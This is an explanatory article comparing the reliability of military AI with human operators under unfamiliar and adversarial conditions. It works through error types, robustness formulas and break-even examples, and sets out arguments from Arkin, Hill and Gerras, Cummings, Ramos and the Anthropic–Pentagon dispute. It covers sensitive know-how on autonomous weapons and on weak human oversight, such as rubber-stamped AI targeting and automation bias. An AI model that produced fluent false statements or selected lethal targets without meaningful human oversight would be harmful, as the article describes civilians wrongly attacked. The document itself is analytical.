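# Reliability of military AI compared with human operators in unfamiliar and adversarial conditions

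## What is being compared, and how reliability is measured

Military AI is software that does work armed forces would otherwise give to trained people, such as steering a drone, finding a vehicle in a video feed or drafting a plan of attack. Software that recognizes targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides there. People have long disagreed about whether such software is more reliable than human operators, and the two camps often compare different things.

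Whether a human operator or an AI system is more reliable can't be judged until the task, the conditions and what counts as failure are fixed. For example, a drone pilot ten hours into a shift and a guidance program might be given the same target, a truck parked at a tree line. The pilot watches a grainy video feed and flies by hand, while the program locks on to a patch of the image and steers toward it. On a clear afternoon, most people would expect the program to do better. But if smoke drifts across the road, or the truck's crew parks a plywood copy beside the real one, the pilot may work out what has happened or may be too tired to notice. The program may steer into the plywood or may cope perfectly well, depending on what its designers prepared it for.

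### Reliability, robustness and the human baseline

Engineers define reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The wording comes from an international standard, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts it for AI in the United States. For a weapon or the person using it, reliability in practice means how often the system or person does the assigned task correctly under stated conditions.

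Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence that fits both. Old test results may no longer apply once engineers change the model or people use it somewhere new. Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of how often crews used the system without an accident, not just a list of accidents. This matters a good deal for war, where the news covers accidents but few uneventful missions.

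Robustness is how little performance falls when conditions change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it as a ratio, the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, with a ceiling of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate, changed conditions}}{\text{success rate, normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

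A system that succeeds 80 percent of the time in normal conditions and 60 percent in changed ones has a robustness score of 0.75, the ratio of the second rate to the first. The ratio doesn't measure how good the system was to begin with, so a gunner who hits only one target in five in any weather gets a perfect score.

The human baseline is the measured performance of trained people on the same task under the same conditions. Using rested experts with a clear picture biases the comparison toward humans, while using exhausted recruits biases it toward the machine. The right comparison is often with a crew. CSIS reports that a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. A guidance program replaces part of the pilot's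 work but none of the commander's. The operator is the person who flies, aims, classifies or plans in the role being compared. A supervisor approves, watches or can stop what a machine does, which is a different job with its own kinds of errors.

Most of the disagreement is about unfamiliar and adversarial conditions. Unfamiliar conditions differ from those a system's developers trained and tested it on, or from those a person trained for; engineers call this change distribution shift. Adversarial conditions are those an opponent has shaped to cause failure, by deception or disruption. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe a target-recognition system that may do very well in clear weather but fail in fog (an unfamiliar condition) or against camouflage designed to defeat it (an adversarial one).

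An adversarial condition can also be familiar, such as a decoy of a type that the developers put in the training data. And a situation can be unfamiliar to only the human or only the machine. Fog that was missing from a program's training images is familiar to a pilot who learned to fly in it. A saturation attack by two hundred drones may be new to every human crew but well covered in a machine's simulator. So a fair test has to describe conditions by what is happening in the environment (fog, decoys, a lost radio link) and measure both parties in each. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs weapons with autonomous functions, requires testing to give confidence that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

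### Two kinds of error

An operator or a machine can attack something that is not a valid target (a false positive) or overlook a valid target (a false negative). A single success rate does not distinguish between these errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and 10 of them belong to the enemy. A program that never flags anything classifies 990 vehicles correctly, a score of 99 percent, but it is useless because it finds no enemy vehicles. A second program finds 9 of the 10 enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 10 of the 990 others. It classifies 989 correctly, a score of 98.9 percent. This program is useful, but it also puts 10 non-enemy vehicles on the target list alongside the 9 real ones. A commander would treat the two programs differently even though their scores are almost identical.

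Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If engineers set a program to flag only what it scores as near certain, it will make fewer wrong attacks but miss more targets. Officers get much the same result from people when they tighten the rules for opening fire. Any comparison of people and machines therefore has to report both errors, or hold one constant while comparing the other. The Department of Defense calls the more serious error "unintended engagement", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit. The department wants such engagements reduced to acceptable levels while the mission still gets done, and it rules out reaching zero risk by never firing.

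An AI system can also refer a decision to a person instead of making it. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behavior when the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion. Similarly, the US directive requires a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack within the limits its commanders set. Whether a referral should count as a success depends on whether an operator is available and can still be reached by radio.

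### Four kinds of machine

"Military AI" covers machines with very little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines the systems that armies use or may soon use and concludes that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. The most important difference for reliability is how a machine acquired its behavior, because that largely determines where it fails.

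**Rule-based automation** follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Anti-radar weapons such as Israel's Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar signals, are of this older type. Engineers can inspect the rules and predict what the weapon will do, but it fails in cases they did not foresee, such as a radar of the right type moved next to a hospital.

**Learned image recognition** works from examples. Engineers show a program many labeled pictures and adjust it until its labels match theirs. Hanwha Aerospace, which makes South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, trained such a program on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of footage at the frame rate of a cinema film, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that kills crews. The comparison is a little unfair because well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than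 neighboring frames of a film do, and Wood and colleagues allow that the stills were probably chosen with care. But the number of frames doesn't show that the training was sufficient either, because that depends on how many different situations the pictures cover.

**Learned flight controllers** learn by practice, usually in a simulator, where a program tries maneuvers repeatedly and keeps those that earn a reward. The German firm Helsing tested one called Centaur in mock air combat, where it flew a Gripen-E fighter, supervised by a human on board, against another Gripen flown by a pilot. Helsing describes the training as decades of virtual air combat in 24 hours, which is more practice than any human pilot can get. Because all of that training is virtual, the places to look for weaknesses are where the simulated air, sensors or opponents differ from real ones.

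**General-purpose models** are large AI models, such as Claude or GPT, that handle many kinds of task through language, images and code. Their typical error is a fluent but false statement, which can be hard to spot in a staff paper. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described US government use of its models for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. As of April 2026, the US military was not publicly known to have put any leading model of this kind inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then refused to allow that use because, he said, leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". People often cite his remark in arguments about military AI in general, but it is a judgment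 about general-purpose models at that time and provides little evidence about systems such as Harpy or Centaur.

### Five roles

The same machine can also be used for quite different jobs. An image-recognition program can steer a missile, or it can mark vehicles for an analyst at headquarters to check. The job determines which person to compare the program with and what an error means.

| Role | What the machine does | Human baseline | Attacking or choosing wrongly | Missing |
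|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Steers a drone or missile to a target that a person has chosen | Pilot flying the same approach | Hits something nearby | Fails to reach the target |
| Target recognition | Labels objects in images or other sensor data | Image analyst or gunner | Labels a civilian truck as military | Overlooks a hidden tank |
| Air defense | Sorts incoming objects and aims or fires interceptors | Crew at a radar console | Fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft | Lets a missile through |
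| Planning | Proposes courses of action: forces, weapons and timing for a task | Staff officers | Recommends a plan that cannot work or breaks orders | Leaves out a better plan |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets after activation, with no further human action | Operator who would search, identify and fire | Attacks something the commander did not intend | Passes over a valid target |

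"Autonomous weapon" is the only term in the table defined by what people no longer do rather than by the technology. Under the US directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone through the last stretch to a target already chosen, counts as "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator picked that particular target or group of targets. Picking only a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not enough.

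In practice the line is unclear. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one of the American definitions, depending on the mode their crews select, and gives the example of a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. The CSIS paper says that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The American definitions may also change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, with a deadline of 90 days, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

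### Why an average score cannot settle it

Suppose now that somebody has fixed the task, the role and the meaning of failure, and has measured a machine and a person separately in each condition. (How anyone gets trustworthy rates before a war is a hard problem of its own.) Overall success is then a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of cases that fall under condition $i$, and $s_i$ is the success rate in that condition. The shares add up to 1.

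Take two conditions and some invented numbers. A machine succeeds 95 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 50 percent in unfamiliar ones. A person succeeds 85 percent and 70 percent of the time. On the ratio above, the machine's robustness is 0.53 and the person's 0.82. If $u$ is the share of unfamiliar cases, then:

$$S_{\text{machine}} = 0.95(1-u) + 0.50u = 0.95 - 0.45u$$

$$S_{\text{person}} = 0.85(1-u) + 0.70u = 0.85 - 0.15u$$

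The machine and the person are equally reliable when $0.10 = 0.30u$, that is, when one case in three is unfamiliar, and both then succeed 80 percent of the time. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the machine succeeds 90.5 percent of the time and the person 83.5 percent. If one in two is unfamiliar, the machine succeeds 72.5 percent of the time and the person 77.5 percent. Only the mix of cases differs between these results; the machine and the person are the same throughout.

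An average score from a test range depends on the mix of conditions tested there, so it applies to a battlefield only if the mix there is similar. An enemy has a strong incentive to make the conditions different.

The break-even point also moves when any of the four rates changes. If fatigue lowers the person's rate by ten points in both conditions, the machine stays ahead until two-thirds of cases are unfamiliar. If the person is rested and better training raises the machine's rate in unfamiliar conditions from 50 to 60 percent, the break-even point is one half. The comparison therefore depends largely on how much fatigue lowers human performance and how much machine performance falls in unfamiliar conditions, both of which researchers can measure.

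The 50 percent success rate could describe two very different machines. One fails at random, like a coin toss, on every unfamiliar case. The other always succeeds over sand and always fails over snow, and meets each half the time. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two with a consistency score. They run each task several times, compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ from the task's success rate $\hat{p}$, and average over the tasks. The coin-toss machine scores 0 and the sand-and-snow machine scores 1. The difference matters because a commander can keep the second machine out of the snow but can't predict which cases the first will fail on.

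People hold three views of military AI, depending on how they estimate these numbers. Those who favor machines expect most cases to be familiar enough, and expect tired and frightened people to do much worse than their training scores, so they conclude that machines would perform better overall. Critics expect unfamiliar and adversarial cases to make up a large share of any real war, including the part that decides it, and expect machines to fail in those cases more often than people do. A third group sees no reason to choose between people and machines based on the total, and would assign each task, in each condition, to whichever does it better.

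## The case that machines are steadier than people

People who expect machines to be more reliable than soldiers usually start by pointing to soldiers' failings. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument around 2010. In 2024, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, extended it to commanders' decisions.

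### A robot can afford to wait

Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car coming fast and can't tell whether the driver is attacking or lost. Waiting a few more seconds would make this clear but might get the soldier killed, so the soldier fires. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot would not need to shoot first, because its designers need not give it a drive to protect itself. Its commander can let it wait and accept losing it if the driver attacks. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy.

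Arkin also argues that machines need not share the anger that contributes to war crimes. He lists revenge for heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in killing among the causes, and sees no reason to build any of them into a machine. His main evidence is a 2006 survey of US soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The survey supports his claim about anger, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would mistake a civilian for a fighter, which Arkin lists among the unsolved problems.

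Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His remaining reasons have less to do with steadiness. He expects robots to have better sensors, combine data from many sources faster, and report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

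Arkin expects a robot to behave more ethically than human soldiers "under comparable circumstances", not to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary crews make 8 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 engagements, the best crews make 3, and a machine makes 5. Replacing ordinary crews with the machine would prevent three wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements, even though the machine falls short of the ideal. Arkin adds that the machine must not do the military job worse than soldiers do, since otherwise a robot that never fired would meet the standard.

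Some of the benefit comes from moving people out of danger, which remote control also does. A pilot in Nevada flying a drone over Afghanistan is not at risk of being shot. Arkin thinks distance creates its own problem, which he calls "numbed killing", and he notes that abuses with Predator and Reaper drones happened with human operators directly in charge. His case for autonomy over remote control therefore depends less on removing the fear of death than on avoiding human anger, fixed beliefs and slow processing of information.

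A robot can hold fire safely only if nothing else is at risk. A machine defending the *Vincennes* would not have feared for itself, but it would still have had to protect the crew and decide quickly. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for arms-control talks in Geneva, describes both situations. Robots that scout ahead of a patrol reduce the need for troops to return fire immediately, when they have the least time to take precautions for civilians. Automatic guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells can't wait, but they give commanders more time to work out a response.

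Arkin thought machines could meet his standard, "but not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. A robot would have to recognize wounded or surrendering people, which he called a profound technological challenge. He supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they met international standards, but opposed an outright ban as premature. Even so, he wrote that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

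### From the soldier to the commander

Hill and Gerras published their three essays in September 2024 in War Room, the War College's online journal. In the first, *Meat Versus Machines*, they challenge the belief that intuition gives people a permanent advantage over machines. They distinguish three kinds of intuition. They set aside metaphysical intuition, a spiritual access to truth, because it can't be tested. They describe evolutionary intuition, or gut feeling, as fast but full of biases, and treat expert intuition as the serious candidate for a lasting human advantage.

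The evidence on expert judgment is mixed. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly match a fire to ones they remember and usually find a good course of action. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes as well as clinicians did, or better. To explain the difference, Daniel Kahneman argued that experts become reliable only where the environment is predictable, practice is frequent, and feedback is quick and clear. Hill and Gerras argue that war seldom meets any of these conditions, and that it kills many of the people who might have learned from a mistake. Experts also often reach a different conclusion when they see the same data again.

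This is a good argument against assuming that people are better, which is the only purpose Hill and Gerras claim for the essay. It does less to show that machines are better, because a learned system also needs regular patterns and feedback. Practice in a simulator can make up for a lack of these only as far as the simulator resembles real war. Meehl's formulas were based on records of past cases, which an army facing a new kind of attack doesn't have.

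The second essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (Hill and Gerras, 2024), is about people and machines working together. American policy at the time was to let AI advise while a person decided, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had said "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Hill and Gerras argue that this arrangement will break down in intense fighting even if human judgment is better. The title comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that all is well, and orders the belt to go faster.

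Hill and Gerras expect human decisions to deteriorate in three steps:

1. **Demand rises.** More sensors, large numbers of autonomous machines and complex networks produce decisions that are both faster and harder, and the people making them can't slow the clock.
2. **A bottleneck forms.** Tired and overloaded people decide badly, late or not at all. Each delay makes the next decision more out of date, because the machines waiting for an answer have to act together.
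3. **People improvise.** They could ask for help, but everyone else is overloaded too, and military culture discourages giving up. So they find shortcuts.

Hill and Gerras describe three such shortcuts, each of which clears the backlog while leaving a person nominally in charge. A commander can bundle many small machine recommendations into one large approval and lose track of what it contains. An operator can accept whatever the machine proposes, which psychologists call automation bias when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. Or someone can change the system's settings without permission, for example by marking urgent decisions as routine or letting the machine handle more cases alone. Hill and Gerras expect improvised shortcuts to make large accidents more likely, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that small errors in tightly connected systems can quickly grow into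 such accidents.

Their example of excessive deference is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. An officer who worked with it said he gave each target about 20 seconds and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This supports the third step well, since the human check had become a formality, but it doesn't show that the machine would have done well alone. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) mentions a reported error rate of 10 percent for Lavender and concludes from the same episode that human review needs stronger safeguards, such as minimum review procedures. Anyone who prefers to remove the person must also believe that the machine's recommendations are good enough without review, or that an army that slows down to check them will lose.

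Hill and Gerras believe something close to that. In the third essay, *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They also separate two objections that people often confuse. "We should not do it" is a moral claim about letting machines decide to kill, while "We cannot do it" is a prediction about technology. Hill and Gerras take the moral claim seriously but deny that it is evidence for the prediction. They suspect that many people who doubt the machines' abilities are expressing a wish. Likewise, proof that a machine was more reliable than any soldier would not settle whether an army should use it.

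Their standard is also stricter than Arkin's. They want military AI to "be better than the best" human experts in rigorous tests of complex and uncertain battles, so they would reject the machine in the example above, which made 5 wrongful attacks while the best crews made 3. If machines still failed after decades of honest effort and hundreds of billions of dollars, they would accept that the skeptics were right. Yet in the same essay they call AI that surpasses human decision-making in war "inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with letting tests decide.

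### Who holds the view now

Hill has since gone further in *Alien Oracles* (2025), written with Dustin Blair, a serving Army officer and the chief of fires at US Army Cyber Command. They predict that AI will make strategic judgments that "far surpass human capabilities in certain complex domains", including plans that commanders can't understand. Their leading examples are games, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. But games have fixed rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner, all of which Hill and Gerras said war lacks. Others at the War College disagree. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf argue that AI cannot master the art of command, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine cites planning experiments at the college in questioning whether commanders will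 soon carry out strategies made by machines.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, grants in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that AI may reduce the danger from fear, anger and fatigue, all of which can lead to violations of the laws of war. She worries more that people will trust AI too much.

Governments make narrower claims. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States wrote that a computer might perform some functions better than a person, citing defensive weapons such as Phalanx, which hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. It also noted that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgment, which supports much of Hill and Gerras's argument. Even so, American delegates in Geneva in March 2026 still insisted on human judgment and responsibility while rejecting the phrase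 "human control", according to the Lieber Institute. Russia's delegate told a United Nations meeting in 2023 that such weapons can be more effective than a human operator and reduce error. In 2025, though, Russia described human control as "an important constraint".

### Four claims inside the view

The case that machines are steadier than people makes four claims: machines pay constant attention, feel no fear, remember perfectly, and perform identically in every copy. Each claim is partly true because of how engineers build the machines, but each also includes a prediction about how missions will turn out, which needs separate evidence.

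**Constant attention.** A program applies the same procedure to the last frame of a night's video as to the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rested analyst finds 85 percent of targets and loses two percentage points an hour, while a machine always finds 75 percent. After $t$ hours:

$$s_{\text{person}}(t) = 0.85 - 0.02t, \qquad s_{\text{machine}}(t) = 0.75$$

After five hours the machine's detection rate is higher than the person's, and over a ten-hour shift the two find the same number of targets if targets arrive at a steady rate. The machine's construction explains why its rate stays flat, but not why the rate should be 75 percent rather than 40. A program can watch a plywood truck all night and still misclassify it as a real one. How quickly people's performance declines has to be measured. The machine's rate also stays flat only while conditions stay the same, since a lens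 can ice over and a processor can track only so many objects at once.

A guidance program feels no fear or other emotion, and it has no drive to preserve itself unless designers add one. Proponents therefore expect it to hold fire when it should. But people still choose how certain the machine must be before it attacks. A commander who is angry, or under pressure to report more enemy dead, can lower that threshold for a thousand machines at once. Schneider adds that removing emotion also removes empathy, disgust and horror, which sometimes stop people from killing.

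**Perfect recall.** "We tire, make mistakes, get emotional, and forget," Hill and Gerras write. Software can store a map, a list of protected sites or a set of orders and retrieve it unchanged, and the United States argues that automatic logs would help investigators find out what a weapon did. But only stored records can be retrieved exactly. A learned system doesn't keep its training examples in a file, so a general-purpose model can misstate a fact that was in its training material. Even an accurately stored record may be out of date, for example if a hospital has moved since someone compiled the list.

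**Identical copies.** Two copies of a program with the same settings and the same input give the same output, unless the program includes some randomness, as general-purpose models often do. In the field their cameras and positions differ, so their inputs do too. Uniformity has a clear benefit, because engineers can correct an error once and send the correction to every machine, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers. It also makes failures come together. If each of $n$ drones fails with probability $p$, the average number of failures is $np$. The usual spread around that average, the standard deviation, is

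$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two drones. With 100 drones and a 10 percent failure rate, the average is 10 failures per mission whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent ($\rho = 0$), the standard deviation is 3, and a commander can plan on losing roughly 7 to 13 drones. If they are perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$), it is 30: nine missions in ten go without a failure, and in the tenth all 100 drones fail. Engineers call a single fault that makes many systems fail together a common-cause failure. Human crews are not fully independent either, since they share training and orders, but they are not copies of one another.

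To avoid depending on one system, Hill and Blair propose that several independently developed AIs work on the same problem and that a person step in when their answers differ. Artillery crews use a similar check, firing only when separate calculations agree. This approach gives up uniformity for a chance to catch errors. It works only if the systems make different mistakes, and systems trained on similar data may agree on a wrong answer.

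## The case that machines fail where war is hardest

Critics of military AI can expect machines to do worse than people in war even while accepting that machines do not tire or panic. A program that applies the same procedure every time will also apply it in situations where the procedure does not fit, and critics expect mistakes in those situations to do the most harm.

Suppose, as before, that a machine fails in 5 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, while a person fails in 15 percent and 30 percent. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the machine fails less often overall. Now let a failure in an unfamiliar case, such as bombing a shelter full of families, do $c$ times as much harm as a failure in a familiar one, such as missing a truck. The average harm per case is:

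$$H_{\text{machine}} = 0.9(0.05) + 0.1(0.50)c = 0.045 + 0.05c$$

$$H_{\text{person}} = 0.9(0.15) + 0.1(0.30)c = 0.135 + 0.03c$$

The two are equal when $c = 4.5$. If failures in unfamiliar cases are harmful enough to put $c$ above that, an army does less harm by using the person, even though the machine succeeds more often.

Mary Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, and Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, both expect machines to do badly in such cases, though for different reasons.

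### Cummings's four levels

In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings sorts the reasoning that a complex job requires into four levels.

| Level | What it takes | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Control that is automatic after training | Staying balanced in flight |
| Rule | Following stored procedures | Flying over a set area and taking pictures |
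| Knowledge | Making a plan when no rule fits | Escaping a kind of attack that nobody foresaw |
| Expertise | Imagining and comparing outcomes when much is unknown | Deciding whether a suspicious factory is a lawful target |

Each level depends on the ones below it, since a drone that can't stay balanced can't follow a route. Uncertainty, which Cummings describes as the mismatch between the world and the system's estimate of it, rises with each level. An autopilot handles the skill level by continuously measuring and correcting the aircraft's motion. At the rule level, clouds may hide what the drone is supposed to photograph, but engineers can still list most of the situations in advance. Cummings thinks machines have become highly reliable at both levels, and points to the many military and commercial drones that fly every day.

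She holds that no current drone can manage the top two. People use experience to guess well from partial information, while an AI system updates statistical estimates by methods its engineers set, and those estimates may not match reality when uncertainty is high. For example, an image-recognition program may label a truck as a tank with high confidence, which is a small problem on a reconnaissance flight but a very large one if the drone is armed.

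Her example of failure at the knowledge level is the U.S. Air Force's loss of an MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea in 2023. A Russian jet flew very close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and time delays kept its remote supervisors from stepping in.

This is fairly weak evidence against autonomy, because the remote human operators failed too, and a drone able to change course by itself might have survived. Engineers could also write a rule for the next such encounter, as they have for other emergencies. The Global Hawk drone, for example, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses contact with its operators, according to Cummings's earlier article in Technology and Society, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But a rule written afterward helps only if the next opponent does something similar.

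Cummings illustrates the level of expertise with a decision from the 1991 Gulf War. The United States bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. American officials said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Whoever decided on the attack had to consider whether the plant had ever made either product, whether Iraq could have converted it, and whether the sign was there to deceive. Better image recognition would not have answered those questions. However, people made this decision, and others still dispute whether the target was legitimate. The case shows that such judgments are hard, but gives no reason to think people make them well.

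Cummings finds more systematic evidence in crash reports for self-driving cars. In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software filtered out the rear half. Missed objects account for about 10 percent of crashes in the federal data, and braking for objects that aren't there accounts for about twice as many. Other cars were hit because they did not back up to make room for a reversing truck, as most drivers would without much thought. Cummings gives no crash rate for human drivers in the same situations, so the reports show how machines fail but not whether they fail more often than people. Still, these crashes happened without anyone trying to fool the cars, as an enemy would.

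### A ban with an end condition

Cummings wants governments and other organizations to prohibit the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether on board the weapon or remotely. Generative AI produces text, images or audio, and includes general-purpose models. Her main objection is that it hallucinates, meaning it makes up some or all of an answer. Most of the error rates she cites come from GPT-4 and may not hold for current models.

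She doesn't think supervision solves the problem, because a model that often produces false information overloads the people checking it, especially when they have little time, and makes automation bias more likely. So she would not allow generative AI in weapons even as an assistant.

The prohibition would last until researchers could predict when hallucinations are likely and engineers had a science of testing and certifying such systems, with physical ranges for testing them safely in realistic conditions. Cummings proposes these ranges because learned systems mature only through exposure to the real world, and these systems are too unreliable to use there. By her count, military drones went through 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, whereas generative AI has had no comparable military development.

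Cummings overgeneralizes when she writes that neural networks, the learned systems behind most modern AI, give a different output every time, even for the same input. That is true only of models with built-in randomness, as many chat models have. The harder problem with an image-recognition network is predicting its output for a picture unlike any in its training data. Cummings also concedes that AI could succeed where uncertainty is low, "such as striking a building on a sunny day".

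### Ramos's mistaken order

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos makes a similar distinction based on place. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. A street in a war zone, by contrast, is full of rubble, burned-out cars, frightened civilians and enemies hiding among them. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos believes that soldiers work out which by reading intentions and social cues, while a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

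Ramos begins with his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. It had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

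Taken alone, this story supports the case for machines more than the case against them. The people involved were exhausted and in danger, and they may have seen an enemy because they expected one, an error Arkin calls scenario fulfillment. Three matching reports looked like strong evidence, but the snipers and gunners may have shared the expectation that the radio messages created. Ramos himself writes that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions.

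Ramos answers that he wants machines to inform the decision without making it. The story is compatible with that. All his information favored firing, so a machine that had the same information and permission to shoot might well have made the same mistake. But this only shows that bad information can mislead both people and machines. To show that a person should keep the final decision, Ramos would need a case in which the information favored firing and a person rightly refused.

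The division between air and urban combat also has exceptions, because an opponent can create uncertainty even in an empty sky. Cummings's MQ-9 was flying over open water, and the crew of the *Vincennes* was at sea when it mistook an airliner for an attacker.

Success in simulation also does not guarantee success in real combat. In 2020 an algorithm beat an Air Force pilot 5–0 in virtual dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Rage Against the Algorithm* (Afina, 2020) pointed out that the algorithm had complete information about the situation, which poor visibility or electronic interference could take away in a real fight. Learned controllers, including Centaur, have since flown real fighters, though in mock combat.

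### Anthropic's objection and the Pentagon's answer

The best-known recent objection came from Anthropic, a company that sells AI to the military. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that leading models were not reliable enough "today" for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on for the judgment that professional troops show every day.

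Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on making the models more reliable. He gave no error rates and did not say what rate would be good enough.

Pentagon officials replied mostly without discussing how reliable the models were. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. He also said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

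"Human involvement" can mean as little as switching a weapon on. The department's directive, as quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is a looser standard than a human "in the weapons delivery loop", which Cummings says the department insists on. In a monograph for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the department to define appropriate judgment for the whole engagement, rather than focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

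Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that it is undemocratic for a company to add its own policies to the laws Congress writes, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026).

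SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a March podcast in which Michael came closest to comparing machines with people. He imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. A human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to hit, he said, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. He said the military was developing procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk.

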